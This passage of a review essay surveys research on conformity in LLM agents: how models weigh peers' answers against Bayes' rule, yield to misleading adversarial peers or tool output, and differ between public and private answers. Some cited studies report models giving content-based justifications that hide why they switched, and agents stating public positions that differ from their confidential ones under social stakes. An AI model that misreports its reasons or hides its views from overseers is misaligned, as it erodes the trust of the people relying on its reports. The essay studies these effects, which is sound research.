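*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite trend with size. In chains of agents that assessed applications, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to capable models writing more authoritative reasons, which makes it harder for the next agent to disagree. Hashemi's agents saw only numbers, not reasons, so both results could hold. However, high agreement alone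 is weak evidence of a cascade, since accurate models share many errors even when they answer independently.

One way to express the loss of independence is an effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group's average. If agent *i*'s original opinion has weight *q*ᵢ in that average, and the weights add up to 1, the effective size is 1/Σ*q*ᵢ². A hundred agents with equal weights count as 100, but if two of them split all the weight equally, the group counts as two. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that if nearly every agent attends mostly to the same source, the effective size stays at eight or below however many agents join. Reading widely does not fully solve this when some agents have a much larger audience. For example, if 99 agents each exchange views only with one central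 agent, the paper's formula gives the group of 100 an effective size of about four. Experiments with real models reproduced the shift between herding and pooling, but the experimenters controlled which messages each agent saw, so the results do not establish how narrowly models read when they choose for themselves.

### How models revise their beliefs

A model can have good information about its peers and still combine it badly with what it already believed. Arghal and colleagues gave LG's EXAONE Deep 32B a starting probability that a car was good and a message of known reliability, then asked it to update the probability. Compared with Bayes' rule, the model changed its estimate too little when the message agreed with its starting belief and too much when the message disagreed. As a result, the model ignored its own signal only when the consensus was stronger than the theory predicts. The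 stated probabilities seem meaningful, since the model bought when they exceeded 50% and refused prices above them.

This habit of overreacting to contrary information protects against cascades because the crowd supplies the starting belief and the private signal is the new information. In a typical conformity experiment, the model starts with its own answer and then hears from the crowd, so the same habit would make it yield too easily. The result comes from one model, and Arghal's team did not test it with the crowd's answer coming second.

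The largest body of data comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, who ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models. Each model received a problem together with a proposed answer, which came either from a user or from a tool such as a calculator. Before showing the proposal, the researchers measured how probable the model already found it. Their results fit a modified form of Bayes' rule:

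final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × factor for the new evidence.

A Bayesian would give its initial view a weight *w* of 1. In arithmetic, all nine models tested gave theirs too little weight, with *w* between 0.20 and 0.65. If *w* is 0.5, the initial odds of 27 to 1 in the worked example shrink to about 5 to 1, and two independent peers answering in a single message would be enough to overturn A, instead of the three the benchmark requires. The weight was even lower when the proposal came from a tool, and one small Gemma model then gave its initial odds no weight.

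A low *w* can still be sensible if the initial odds are overconfident. On 77 to 96% of the problems suitable for this test, depending on the model, the model's favourite wrong answer had more initial support than the correct one. Shrinking such odds departs from Bayes' rule but may improve accuracy. It is harmful on problems the model would have solved alone. Where the model was right 76% of the time by itself, a wrong answer close to the truth reduced its accuracy to 22%.

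Models were also much easier to persuade of mistakes they already tended to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. A Bayesian would also more readily accept an answer it already found plausible. But this tendency makes peers with correlated errors especially dangerous, because a model is most easily persuaded of the errors it shares with them, and their agreement on those answers is the weakest evidence of what is true.

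Kawada and Kellis also tested independence in a limited way. A second message that supported the first added less than the first had. They explain this by saying that each new message weakens everything the model believed before, including what it took from the previous message. For independent sources this is a mistake, since the second should count as much as the first. Models largely discounted a second message that was identical to the first, which is correct for a copy. This discounting fits poorly with Hu and Qu's hypothesis that models count repeated assertions as independent evidence, although a repeated calculator report differs from six lines that each assert an answer.

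Other results fit poorly with the idea that models weigh evidence at all. In logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check them. When researchers presented the same solutions as suggestions, it gave every one as its answer. If it had used its own check, it would have given those suggestions no weight.

An agent that did the arithmetic correctly could still misinterpret what its peers say. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) moved the updating out of the model and into an explicit formula. A language model only wrote the agents' statements and scored how strongly each one supported a policy. Twenty easily persuaded agents, whose average support started at 0.50, should have settled near that value. They did with GPT-5.4, but they settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama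 4 Scout, because small errors in expressing and reading opinions accumulated in one direction.

### When discussion beats a vote

Discussion, unlike voting, lets agents change their answers, so it can correct a wrong majority, but only if the agents who disagree say so. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with two main quantities: *p*, the probability that an agent is right before the discussion, and *c*, the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when its private answer differs.

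In each round, every agent sees what several others have said. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority withholds its view with probability *c*. If it does, it also privately adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. An agent that states its own view may reconsider it, with a probability that rises with the amount of dissent it sees. The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which full dissent moves agents from wrong to right minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong.

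Consider a group in which almost everyone is wrong. The few who are right lose members at the rate *ca*, by withholding and then adopting the wrong answer. They gain members at the net rate (1 − *c*)γ, because the dissent they voice makes others reconsider. Each round therefore multiplies the size of the correct minority by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows only if this exceeds 1, so *c* must be below the critical value *c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, *c*\* is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of their dissent and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70%.

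The model thus predicts that discussion beats a vote when *c* is below *c*\* and *p* is below one half, where a vote tends to fail. Above *c*\*, the group can get stuck on a wrong answer, and where it ends up depends on its starting accuracy. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero or negative, and a group that is almost entirely wrong will not recover, however open its members are. Agents who conform in public but keep their private answers can still lead the group to the right answer, because *c*\* approaches 1 as *a* approaches zero.

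Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates from the conversations of nine models. In their main task, five agents chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and only the agents' combined private notes showed that the other was stronger. In every round the researchers recorded each agent's public answer and asked separately for a private one. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion helped less the further *c* lay above *c*\*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value agreement increased it. The relationship also held on two of three other benchmarks but was unclear on the third, which used multi-step questions.

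When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When it published every private answer instead, only GPT-4o mini improved, because the other three models in this test already gave the same answers in public and in private.

The model ranks groups better than it predicts how often they succeed. Groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than it predicts, usually because a decisive private note reached the others, and the model doesn't account for new evidence. The measure of withholding is also broad, because it counts every case in which an agent publicly joins a majority it had privately disagreed with, even when new evidence persuaded it. In reasoning models, the shared evidence usually favoured the majority in these cases and the private answer had also changed, so much of this "withholding" may have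 been a reasonable response to what the agent could see.

Discussion helped all six models tested more when reasoning was turned off or set to its lowest level. With reasoning on, agents privately adopted the majority's answer at least as often, and their net correction rate was lower. Reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini, although the weaker model, shared the decisive evidence with the group more often and gained more from discussion.

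## Whether models follow a majority for the evidence it carries

Under Bayes' rule, how much a majority should sway a model depends on how accurate and independent its members are and how confident the model already is. In experiments, the model sees the majority as text that includes an answer, repeated some number of times, with labels for the speakers and sometimes their reasons. If models follow majorities for the evidence they carry, they should respond only to the parts of the text that bear on whether the answer is right. Several experiments test this by changing one part of the text at a time.

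### Repeated answers without speakers

Hu and Qu designed their before-and-after test to separate the effect of an answer from the effect of who gives it. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, on seven sets of questions. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so any change between its first and second answers came from the text inserted between them. In the main comparison, this text always had six lines asserting the same option, and only the speakers varied.

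| Inserted text | Right answers changed to wrong ones (lines assert a wrong option) | Wrong answers corrected (lines assert the right option) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, no option asserted | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders, no option asserted | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is X", no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% |
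| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the effect occurs even when the text is not attributed to any speaker. Adding the labels "Person 1" to "Person 6" lowered the harmful revision rate on average, although it raised the rate in Llama and Gemma. Attributing the text to an expert panel raised the rate in all six models, by 1.6 to 29.7 percentage points. A model that weighs evidence should trust professors more than anonymous text. It should also give up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, because it is usually less sure of them, but these models gave up both at about the same rate.

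Two further conditions are harder to reconcile with weighing evidence. In the first, three lines asserted the right option and three asserted a wrong one, so they should have cancelled out and left the model's first answer unchanged. Models still abandoned 44.3% of their right answers when the lines were unattributed, and 36.5% when they came from labelled persons. In the second, all six unattributed lines agreed with a model's right answer, yet it switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time, more often than after six neutral reminders. So part of the harmful revision rate comes from asking again with extra text in the prompt, whatever that text asserts.

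Even when models had given their answer a probability above 99%, the unattributed lines overturned it between 52% and 70% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many independent sources the lines represent. On a four-option question with odds of 200 to 1 against the asserted option, six independent sources would justify a switch if each were right only about 45% of the time, whereas a single source would have to be right 98.5% of the time. Because the six lines were identical and had no speaker, there was little reason to assume that they came from six sources.

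To test the effect of numbers, Hu and Qu ran Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions. They compared one, two, three and six identical lines without a speaker with the same numbers of differently named speakers. By Bayes' rule, only the additional speakers should count as new evidence. Harmful revision rose from 51.3% with one speaker to 67.2% with two and 68.6% with three, then fell to 62.7% with six. But one line without a speaker produced a rate of 91.6%, higher than with any number of speakers tested, and repeating the line lowered the rate, to 74.7% with six lines. This counts against Hu and Qu's hypothesis that models treat repetitions as accumulating evidence. They suggest that a single line works as a concise hint, while many identical lines begin to act as a disturbance.

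Another test on these two models used a short clause to describe where six identical lines came from. Harmful revision was between 85% and 99% when the source was a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, or when the prompt gave no source. It fell to 52.0% when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string, still far above the roughly 7.5% of right answers that these models changed after a simple request to double-check. The models therefore used the description, but not nearly enough, since text that the prompt had declared irrelevant should have had no effect.

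The effect does not depend on exact wording, since paraphrased lines worked as well as identical ones. It does depend on the option being real, since harmful revision was only 15.2% when the lines gave a nonexistent option, "(E)", as the answer. When the experimenters hid the answer options, harmful revision was still 75.4%, but a plain request to double-check already produced about 49%, so the lines added much less than in the main test.

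The models' explanations do not help settle why they switched. When Hu and Qu asked for a justification after a switch caused by unattributed lines, 95% of the replies gave reasons based on the question's content, and only 1.4% acknowledged reconsidering. The models also gave their new answers an average probability of 0.92.

### Arguments and claims of agreement

Peers who only state an answer give a model nothing to check. If they also give reasons, a model that knows the subject should be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three small models write short arguments for the same wrong answer to each of 400 humanities questions. They then showed these arguments to Llama 3.1 8B, which on its own had given each right answer a probability above 80%. One set of arguments was meant to persuade, and the other was deliberately weak and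 close to nonsense.

They also varied where the arguments appeared. A chat model's prompt marks each passage as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool the model has called, so the same arguments could appear in the user's message, in an earlier message attributed to the model, or in a tool's output. Some versions ended with the statement that all three sources agreed on the answer.

Their measure, yield, is based on the model's internal state just before it chose a letter, not on its written answers. They counted a question as yielding if that state was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the one for the right answer.

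| Where the arguments appeared | Closing claim of agreement | Yield, strong arguments | Yield, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, unnamed sources | No | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| User's message, unnamed sources | Yes | 81.00% | 45.50% |
| User's message, named models | Yes | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| The model's own earlier replies | No | 70.25% | 46.00% |
| The model's own earlier replies | Yes | 97.75% | 93.00% |
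| Tool output | No | 81.25% | 75.25% |
| Tool output | Yes | 98.00% | 99.75% |

Argument quality made a large difference when the arguments appeared in the user's message, more than 45 points with named peers. The true difference is probably larger, because roughly one in six of the arguments meant to be persuasive accidentally supported the right answer. Excluding the affected questions, the rate of yielding to named peers with strong arguments was 85.23%.

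Argument quality made almost no difference when the prompt claimed agreement and the arguments appeared as the model's own replies or as tool output, partly because yield was already close to 100%. Without the claim, strong arguments had an advantage of 24 points in the model's own replies but only 6 in tool output. Llama accepted near-nonsense from the tool almost as often as the best arguments, even though the tool returned the opinions of other language models, which warrant less trust than a calculator's output.

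The closing line added 45 points to strong arguments from unnamed sources, but most of that increase did not depend on its claim of agreement. The sources gave only their reasons, so the line was also the first explicit statement of which option they supported. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced it with a plain assertion of the answer, yield was already 69.75%. Similarly, most of the effect in Hu and Qu's experiment did not require a speaker. The model did respond to whether a claim was plausible. Yield was 82.25% when the line cited three out of three sources, which matched the three arguments in the prompt, and 64.75% when it cited a hundred out of a hundred.

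The number of wrong peers needed to sway the model depended on where their words appeared. With four peers in the user's message, the model yielded less than 13% of the time if at least one argued for the right answer, but 80.25% of the time if none did. When the same words appeared as the model's own replies, it yielded 60.25% of the time with only three of the four peers wrong.

The need for unanimity does not match the benchmark. If peers are equally reliable and independent, each dissenter cancels one member of the majority, so five peers against one should persuade at least as well as three with no opposition. Yet the yield was 20.0% with five against one, compared with 75.75% with three named peers who all agreed. Copying among the peers cannot explain this, because a dissenter shows that they did not all copy, which makes the others' agreement stronger evidence.

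In another experiment with peers who gave reasons, a simple majority was enough to mislead most models. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent make the final decision after reading responses from five peers, some of whom were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five were wrong. An agent following Bayes' rule would behave in roughly this way if it trusted every peer equally and gave its own view little weight. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared group discussions among models with those among people and found that such thresholds were sharper in models.

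Ko and colleagues found that a misleading peer did more damage if it ran a more capable model or wrote a longer argument. Better arguments generally deserve more weight, and the peer's instructions to mislead are hidden from the model. Length is a poorer guide to an argument's quality, although a longer argument may contain more reasons. The experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of additional reasons.

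Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where in Llama's 32 successive layers the peers' words take effect. They ran each question with and without the peers, then copied the internal state at a single layer from the run without peers into the run with them. Copying at layers 10 to 12 changed nothing. Copying began to restore the right answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 on it recovered about 97% of the probability the right answer had lost. Attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier text to the current position, accounted for the change. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. A model that weighed its peers' words as evidence would also have to use attention to read them, so the finding doesn't show which account is right.

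### Group labels that carry no information

Another way to test whether models weigh evidence is to add information that should make no difference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, ranging from a text version of Asch's lines to college science and logic puzzles. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. Then, in a fresh prompt, they showed it seven peers who all gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The models adopted that letter 13.3% of the time.

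The experimenters next told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled every peer as Blue or Green, without explaining what the groups meant. Models followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time. Swapping the colours gave nearly the same results, so the roughly fourfold difference came from whether the peers shared the model's group, which has no bearing on whether their answer was right.

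Soffer and colleagues found the same tendency with meaningful groups. Models followed AI assistants 17.4% of the time and human participants 11.8%. They followed peers from their own model family 16.4% of the time and GPT models 6.9%. The family label does carry some information, but it is a reason to give related models less weight. Related models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and a small Llama model has little reason to think that other Llama models know more than GPT models do.

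On average across the three kinds of group, the models followed their own group's majority 16.7% of the time and the other group's 7.6%. The gap is well established, but the rise from 13.3% to 16.7% is less certain, because the experimenters ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% towards the person's own group and 8% towards another group. The imitation account explains these results better than the other accounts do, since human writing is full of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers. Soffer and colleagues also think training text is the most likely source.

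They then replaced the group labels with safety credentials. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own standing, the model gave a wrong majority's answer 19.6% of the time if the majority had a credential and 6.2% of the time if it didn't. Safety training is weak evidence that a peer knows college physics, though a model has some reason to be suspicious of an "unaligned" system, which might mislead it on purpose.

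When the models explained their reasoning before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. The effect of the labels, measured by the gap between the two kinds of group, shrank from 9.1 to 2.4 points.

### Experts, track records and stated accuracy

Expertise, by contrast, ought to affect how much weight a model gives to others' answers. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them how one, three, five or nine domain experts, friends or other language models had answered. The groups were always unanimous. The four models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok-3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were larger than most of those in the experiments above.

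When nine experts in the prompt gave the same wrong answer to a question about a short reading passage, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time. With nine language models in place of the experts, the rate was 16.0%, not much more than the 10 to 12% of these questions that the models got wrong with no one else's answer in the prompt. Friends had about the same influence as language models. On moral questions, where the models were less accurate to begin with, the rates were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models.

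The experimenters had chosen each group's answer at random, so following it could not improve accuracy, and they describe the result as pure sensitivity to how the prompt described the source. But a model could not have known the answers were random, and real agreement among nine experts would have been strong evidence. The weight the models gave each group is more informative. For Llama 3.3 70B, nine wrong experts multiplied the odds of their answer by roughly 2,900 on average, nine language models by 40 and nine friends by 10. By Bayes' rule, the shift for experts would be correct if the nine answered independently and were each right about 71% of the time. The equivalent accuracy is 60% for language models and 56% for friends. These accuracies are modest, and it makes sense that experts rank highest and friends lowest.

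When one expert and one language model disagreed about a reading question, the four models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, only 40% of the changes were to the friend's answer. This difference too could reflect a reasonable judgment about who reads a passage more accurately.

A track record lets a model observe a peer's reliability instead of relying on a label. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark built around simulated quiz contests. The prompt shows earlier rounds before peers answer the current question. The experimenters vary how often each peer agreed with the model in those rounds, and they call this rate of agreement "trust". It is a flawed stand-in for accuracy, because a peer who was right when the model was wrong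 loses trust. KAIROS also sorts questions by the model's own certainty.

Song and colleagues report that models typically lost more right answers under peer influence than they gained, and conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they help them. The experiment's design makes this result likely. Each peer repeats the model's answer, gives a plausible wrong alternative or gives a third response, with equal probability. Only the repetition is correct when the model is right, and only the third response when it is wrong, so a peer is right one time in three, which is barely better than guessing among four options.

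The cleanest test gives models the exact accuracy of each source. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* did so in medical, legal and investment cases, where models combined a private clue with the opinions of one to three colleagues. The nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were prompted to reason step by step. They almost always chose the option that the combined evidence favoured. In the investment case, where each source was 70% accurate, they chose it 85.4% of the time when the evidence made it 70% likely to be right, and every time when it was at least 84% likely.

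The models gave both kinds of source slightly too little weight when accuracy was 67% or 70%. In the legal case, where accuracy was only 55%, they gave colleagues' opinions at least 1.55 times the proper weight. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift from using information to something like social pressure. But an opinion that is right 55% of the time should multiply the odds by 1.22. Giving it 1.55 times the proper weight raises that factor to the power of 1.55, which gives 1.37, the correct factor for an opinion that is right 58% of the time. The models thus behaved as if their colleagues were three points more accurate than the prompt said, which gives little reason to infer a social motive. The legal case also differed from the others in subject as well as accuracy, which confounds the comparison.

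### Why baseline conformity ranges from 13% to above 60%

In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models adopted the answer of unanimous wrong peers 13.3% of the time. In Hu and Qu's, models gave up 57.4% of their right answers to labelled persons and 66.5% to unattributed lines. Hu and Qu tested only small models, but the experimental design must account for much of the difference, because two of those models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, took part in both studies. Llama gave up 77.8% of its right answers to Hu and Qu's labelled persons and Qwen gave up 60.9%, while neither conformed more than 16.9% of the time in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. The jury experiment also supports this explanation, since Llama's yield to named peers there was 75.75% and Qwen's was 8.3%.

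The choice of wrong answer explains little of the difference between Hu and Qu's results and those of Soffer and colleagues. When Hu and Qu picked the wrong option at random instead of using the one the model found most plausible, respondents labelled as persons still overturned 48.7% of right answers. Scoring explains even less of the difference. Hu and Qu counted every switch to a wrong answer, while Soffer and colleagues counted only switches to the majority's answer, but this matters little because Soffer's models rarely chose a third option.

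Two other differences between the studies are more promising explanations. Hu and Qu put the model's first answer in the prompt and asked again, which may itself suggest to the model that something was wrong with that answer. Soffer and colleagues used a fresh prompt without the earlier answer. They also gave only a letter after each peer's name, while Hu and Qu wrote full sentences in which the peers asserted the answer. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time in the same models, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

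A model can reasonably doubt its answer when asked for it a second time. But a model that weighs evidence should respond almost identically to a bare letter and to "The answer is C", because both report the same opinion. If the sentence form explains part of the gap, that part supports the view that models respond to wording. Absolute conformity rates are poor measures of a model's general tendency to conform, and comparisons within one experiment, where the rest of the prompt stays the same, are more informative.

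### Why one dissenter helps in some experiments

In Asch's experiments, a truthful ally greatly reduced conformity. Soffer and colleagues found no comparable effect when one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the right letter. Conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But in Kumarappan and Mujoo's study, when one of the three named peers argued for the right answer, the rate of yielding fell from 75.75% to 5.25%.

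A dissenter who says more than a bare letter can have most of the effect without giving reasons. When Kumarappan and Mujoo had a dissenter disagree and state the right answer without an argument, yield still fell to 13.25%, so this dissent had almost 90% of the full effect. It also kept 80 to 90% of the effect when the peers' words appeared as tool output or as the model's own replies. A weak argument for the right answer could be worse than none. In tool output, yield was 67.50% with a weakly argued dissent and 55.25% with an unargued one.

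The different numbers of peers can't explain the conflict either, since one right voice against five wrong ones still kept yield at 20.0%. More likely, the peers' statements had much more influence in the jury experiment, whichever answer they supported. Llama could answer every question correctly, and assertions strong enough to push it away from the right answer could also bring it back. In Soffer and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, a letter beside a participant's name had little influence in either direction. A dissenter also makes any claim of full agreement false. The two studies measured different things, and Kumarappan and Mujoo tested their dissenter only on Llama, so settling the matter would require an experiment that combined both formats in the same models.

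The effect of allies in Soffer and colleagues' results also differed by model size, which can't be seen in averages over all 12 models. Five models between 3 and 14 billion parameters conformed more with one ally than with none. All four models of 27 billion or more conformed less, by between 0.6 and 3.5 points, and their conformity kept falling with each further ally. The smallest models' conformity barely changed with two allies, from 27.8% to 25.2%, but fell to 3.5% with four, when the right answer had a majority, a pattern that resembles a simple count of votes. With reasoning, their conformity declined more gradually, as it should if each new ally counts as some evidence.

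Group labels could reverse the ally's effect. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the truthful ally to the other, adding the ally raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. An extra vote for the right answer is evidence against that answer only if the voter is right less often than chance, and nothing in the prompts suggested that. Reasoning removed this reversal on average.

### Evidence-weighing and stronger models

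These models can use evidence about reliability. They prefer experts to friends, discount implausible claims, and come close to the right weights when the prompt states each source's accuracy and asks for reasoning. But this ability does not explain all their conformity. Small models that answer immediately are swayed by an asserted answer even when the prompt calls the text random or when equal numbers of lines support each side. Models are also influenced by arbitrary groups, a separate effect that is better explained by imitation than by wording alone. The same model could show all three tendencies, with the prompt determining which one dominates.

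None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the most striking failures come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Soffer and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the strongest models to do better. Across the four models they tested with at least 27 billion parameters, only two of 36 model-task combinations showed conformity above 20%. Larger models conformed less mainly because they solved more of the tasks, and reasoning roughly halved conformity overall. But in Hu and Qu's experiment, the effect of unattributed lines rose from 62.1% in the smallest Qwen model to 91.8% in the largest.

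Reasoning may also protect less against peers who argue for their answers than against peers who give only an answer letter. Ko and colleagues report that a reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable to misleading peers. For the strongest models, the most important untested case is therefore a question near the limit of their ability, with peers who give plausible reasons. A model that can solve the problem can check those reasons. On harder questions it has to rely more on information about the peers, so it matters most there whether the model weighs evidence or follows a familiar cue.

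## Whether a model that yields has changed its mind

Someone who gives in to a majority may have come to agree with it or may only be saying so. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two kinds of influence that can produce the same answer. People under informational influence accept what others say as evidence about reality, while people under normative influence conform to meet others' expectations.

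Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's line task with 101 students. Those who answered aloud alongside three confederates gave the same wrong answer as them 7.1 times on average, out of a possible 24. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow students. They still made 5.9 such errors on average, although Asch's subjects made less than one when judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people partly treat others' answers as information, as they would the reading of a measuring instrument. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors behind the partitions more than doubled, to 12.5. Seven of the 15 students offered tickets mentioned an obligation to the group without being asked.

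A rule for learning from others should change what a model represents as true, and therefore its private answers, whereas a rule for fitting in (normative conformity) need only change its public answers. A model gains nothing from approval, so if its conformity is mainly normative, it is probably a habit copied from people.

### When others can see the answer

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tested both kinds of influence in six models. The prompt gave each model a preference, such as displaying an apple rather than a banana in a room, and reported that several colleagues preferred the other option. Four models switched more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did not, but it switched more often when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six switched more often when the colleagues had seen the room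 and knew its colours and lighting. Most of these models therefore responded to both kinds of influence.

The experimenters also compared how the sentence about named voting and the sentence about the colleagues' knowledge changed the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. The experimenters suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms. But sentences with different meanings should affect early layers differently even if both led to conformity in the same way.

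YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, looked for pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because they think the others accept it. Eight models took part in 100 simulated discussions on topics such as a ban on gas leaf blowers. In each group of 20 agents, the prompt gave 16 a private belief against the policy and four a belief in favour. The share of opponents who conformed in public ranged from 64.2% in GPT-4o mini to 93.7% in Kimi K2.7.

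Part of this conformity was obedience to the prompt, which also told the opponents to "Share your thoughts while fitting in." YS therefore removed that goal, along with a statement that most people seemed to support the policy. Conformity then ranged from 52.4% to 91.6%. It fell by 40 points in Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed in Kimi and rose by 10 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro. YS concludes that the conformity emerges from the interaction itself. This is too strong, because each scenario also described an endorsement of the policy, written to put social pressure on dissenters, and the scoring counted neutral statements as conforming. However, human raters found more conformity in GPT-4o mini than the automatic scoring did.

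GPT-4o mini conformed between 55% and 65% of the time in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, with no trend as the groups grew. This is weak evidence about the effect of larger majorities, because only eight agents spoke per round in the main experiment. If the same was true here, agents in larger groups did not hear from more peers. The strength of the endorsement also mattered little. Across all eight models, conformity was 88% when a few peers had casually mentioned the policy and no higher when a chief executive or government had ordered it. An agent conforming to avoid social penalties should have responded to that difference.

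YS asked the agents for their private views only before the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents that conformed still disagreed or the discussion had persuaded them.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents with different roles, such as a junior researcher and a senior professor, debate a decision. They asked each agent for a confidential statement before each public one. The prompt did not tell the agents to agree or to fit in. The junior agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time at first, and roughly 40% of the time when the prompt gave it something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as a grant that depended on the other person. With something to lose, the rate was about 9% in Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

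This is the best evidence of normative influence. If models hide their dissent, discussion would lose much of its advantage over voting. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential statements as the models' true beliefs. In human writing, a junior researcher often agrees in public and complains in private, so a model could produce both statements by playing the role well.

### Private answers to factual questions

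*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' private answers changed more than their public ones. Ten agents running the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of them were adversaries who kept arguing for the same false answer. After every round, the experimenters asked each non-adversarial agent the question in a separate call, and no other agent saw the reply. They tested six models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 143 questions, and used another model to classify the private answers and public messages.

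At the end, 0.6% of agents gave the false answer in private when there was no adversary, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer in private endorsed the false one in public in just 2.3% of their turns, so agents rarely agreed in public while disagreeing in private.

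Huang and colleagues call the difference between the private and public rates "hidden infection", but the agents were not necessarily hiding anything. They had been told to chat naturally, ask questions and compare what others had said. In a conversation like that, someone who agrees with a claim that others keep making has little reason to repeat it.

In the private question, the experimenters told agents to rely on their knowledge "and what was discussed", so an agent that gave a false answer might only have been reporting the discussion. To check this, the experimenters rebuilt the final prompts and asked some of the agents which answer they themselves believed. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed the same and 9.1% became correct. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents were not just staying consistent with what they had said. They could also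 tell their own answer from the group's, since in 13.7% of cases an agent said the group had settled on the false answer but gave the right one as its own.

The adversaries were a minority, so pressure to join a majority cannot explain why the first agents changed their answers. It may have contributed to later changes, since an agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when at least five had.

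The agents learned from others, but not well. On a sample of the questions, 33.0% of agents that had known the right answer ended up with the false one after a discussion with one adversary and eight other ordinary agents, compared with 38.6% after a discussion with the adversary alone. If the other eight had said what they knew and the agents had weighed all speakers equally, the adversary should have had much less influence in the larger group. Knowing the facts also did not guarantee resistance. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's Hy3 both knew 85% of the answers beforehand, but with three adversaries GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80% of those answers and Hy3 gave up only 25%.

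### A premise that nobody states

Even when a model answers privately, its prompt still contains the discussion. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of the original view in the models' internal activity. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. Each model answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. No one wrote "Spain", so a trace of it as the model began to answer "Rome" would have to come from the model's own processing.

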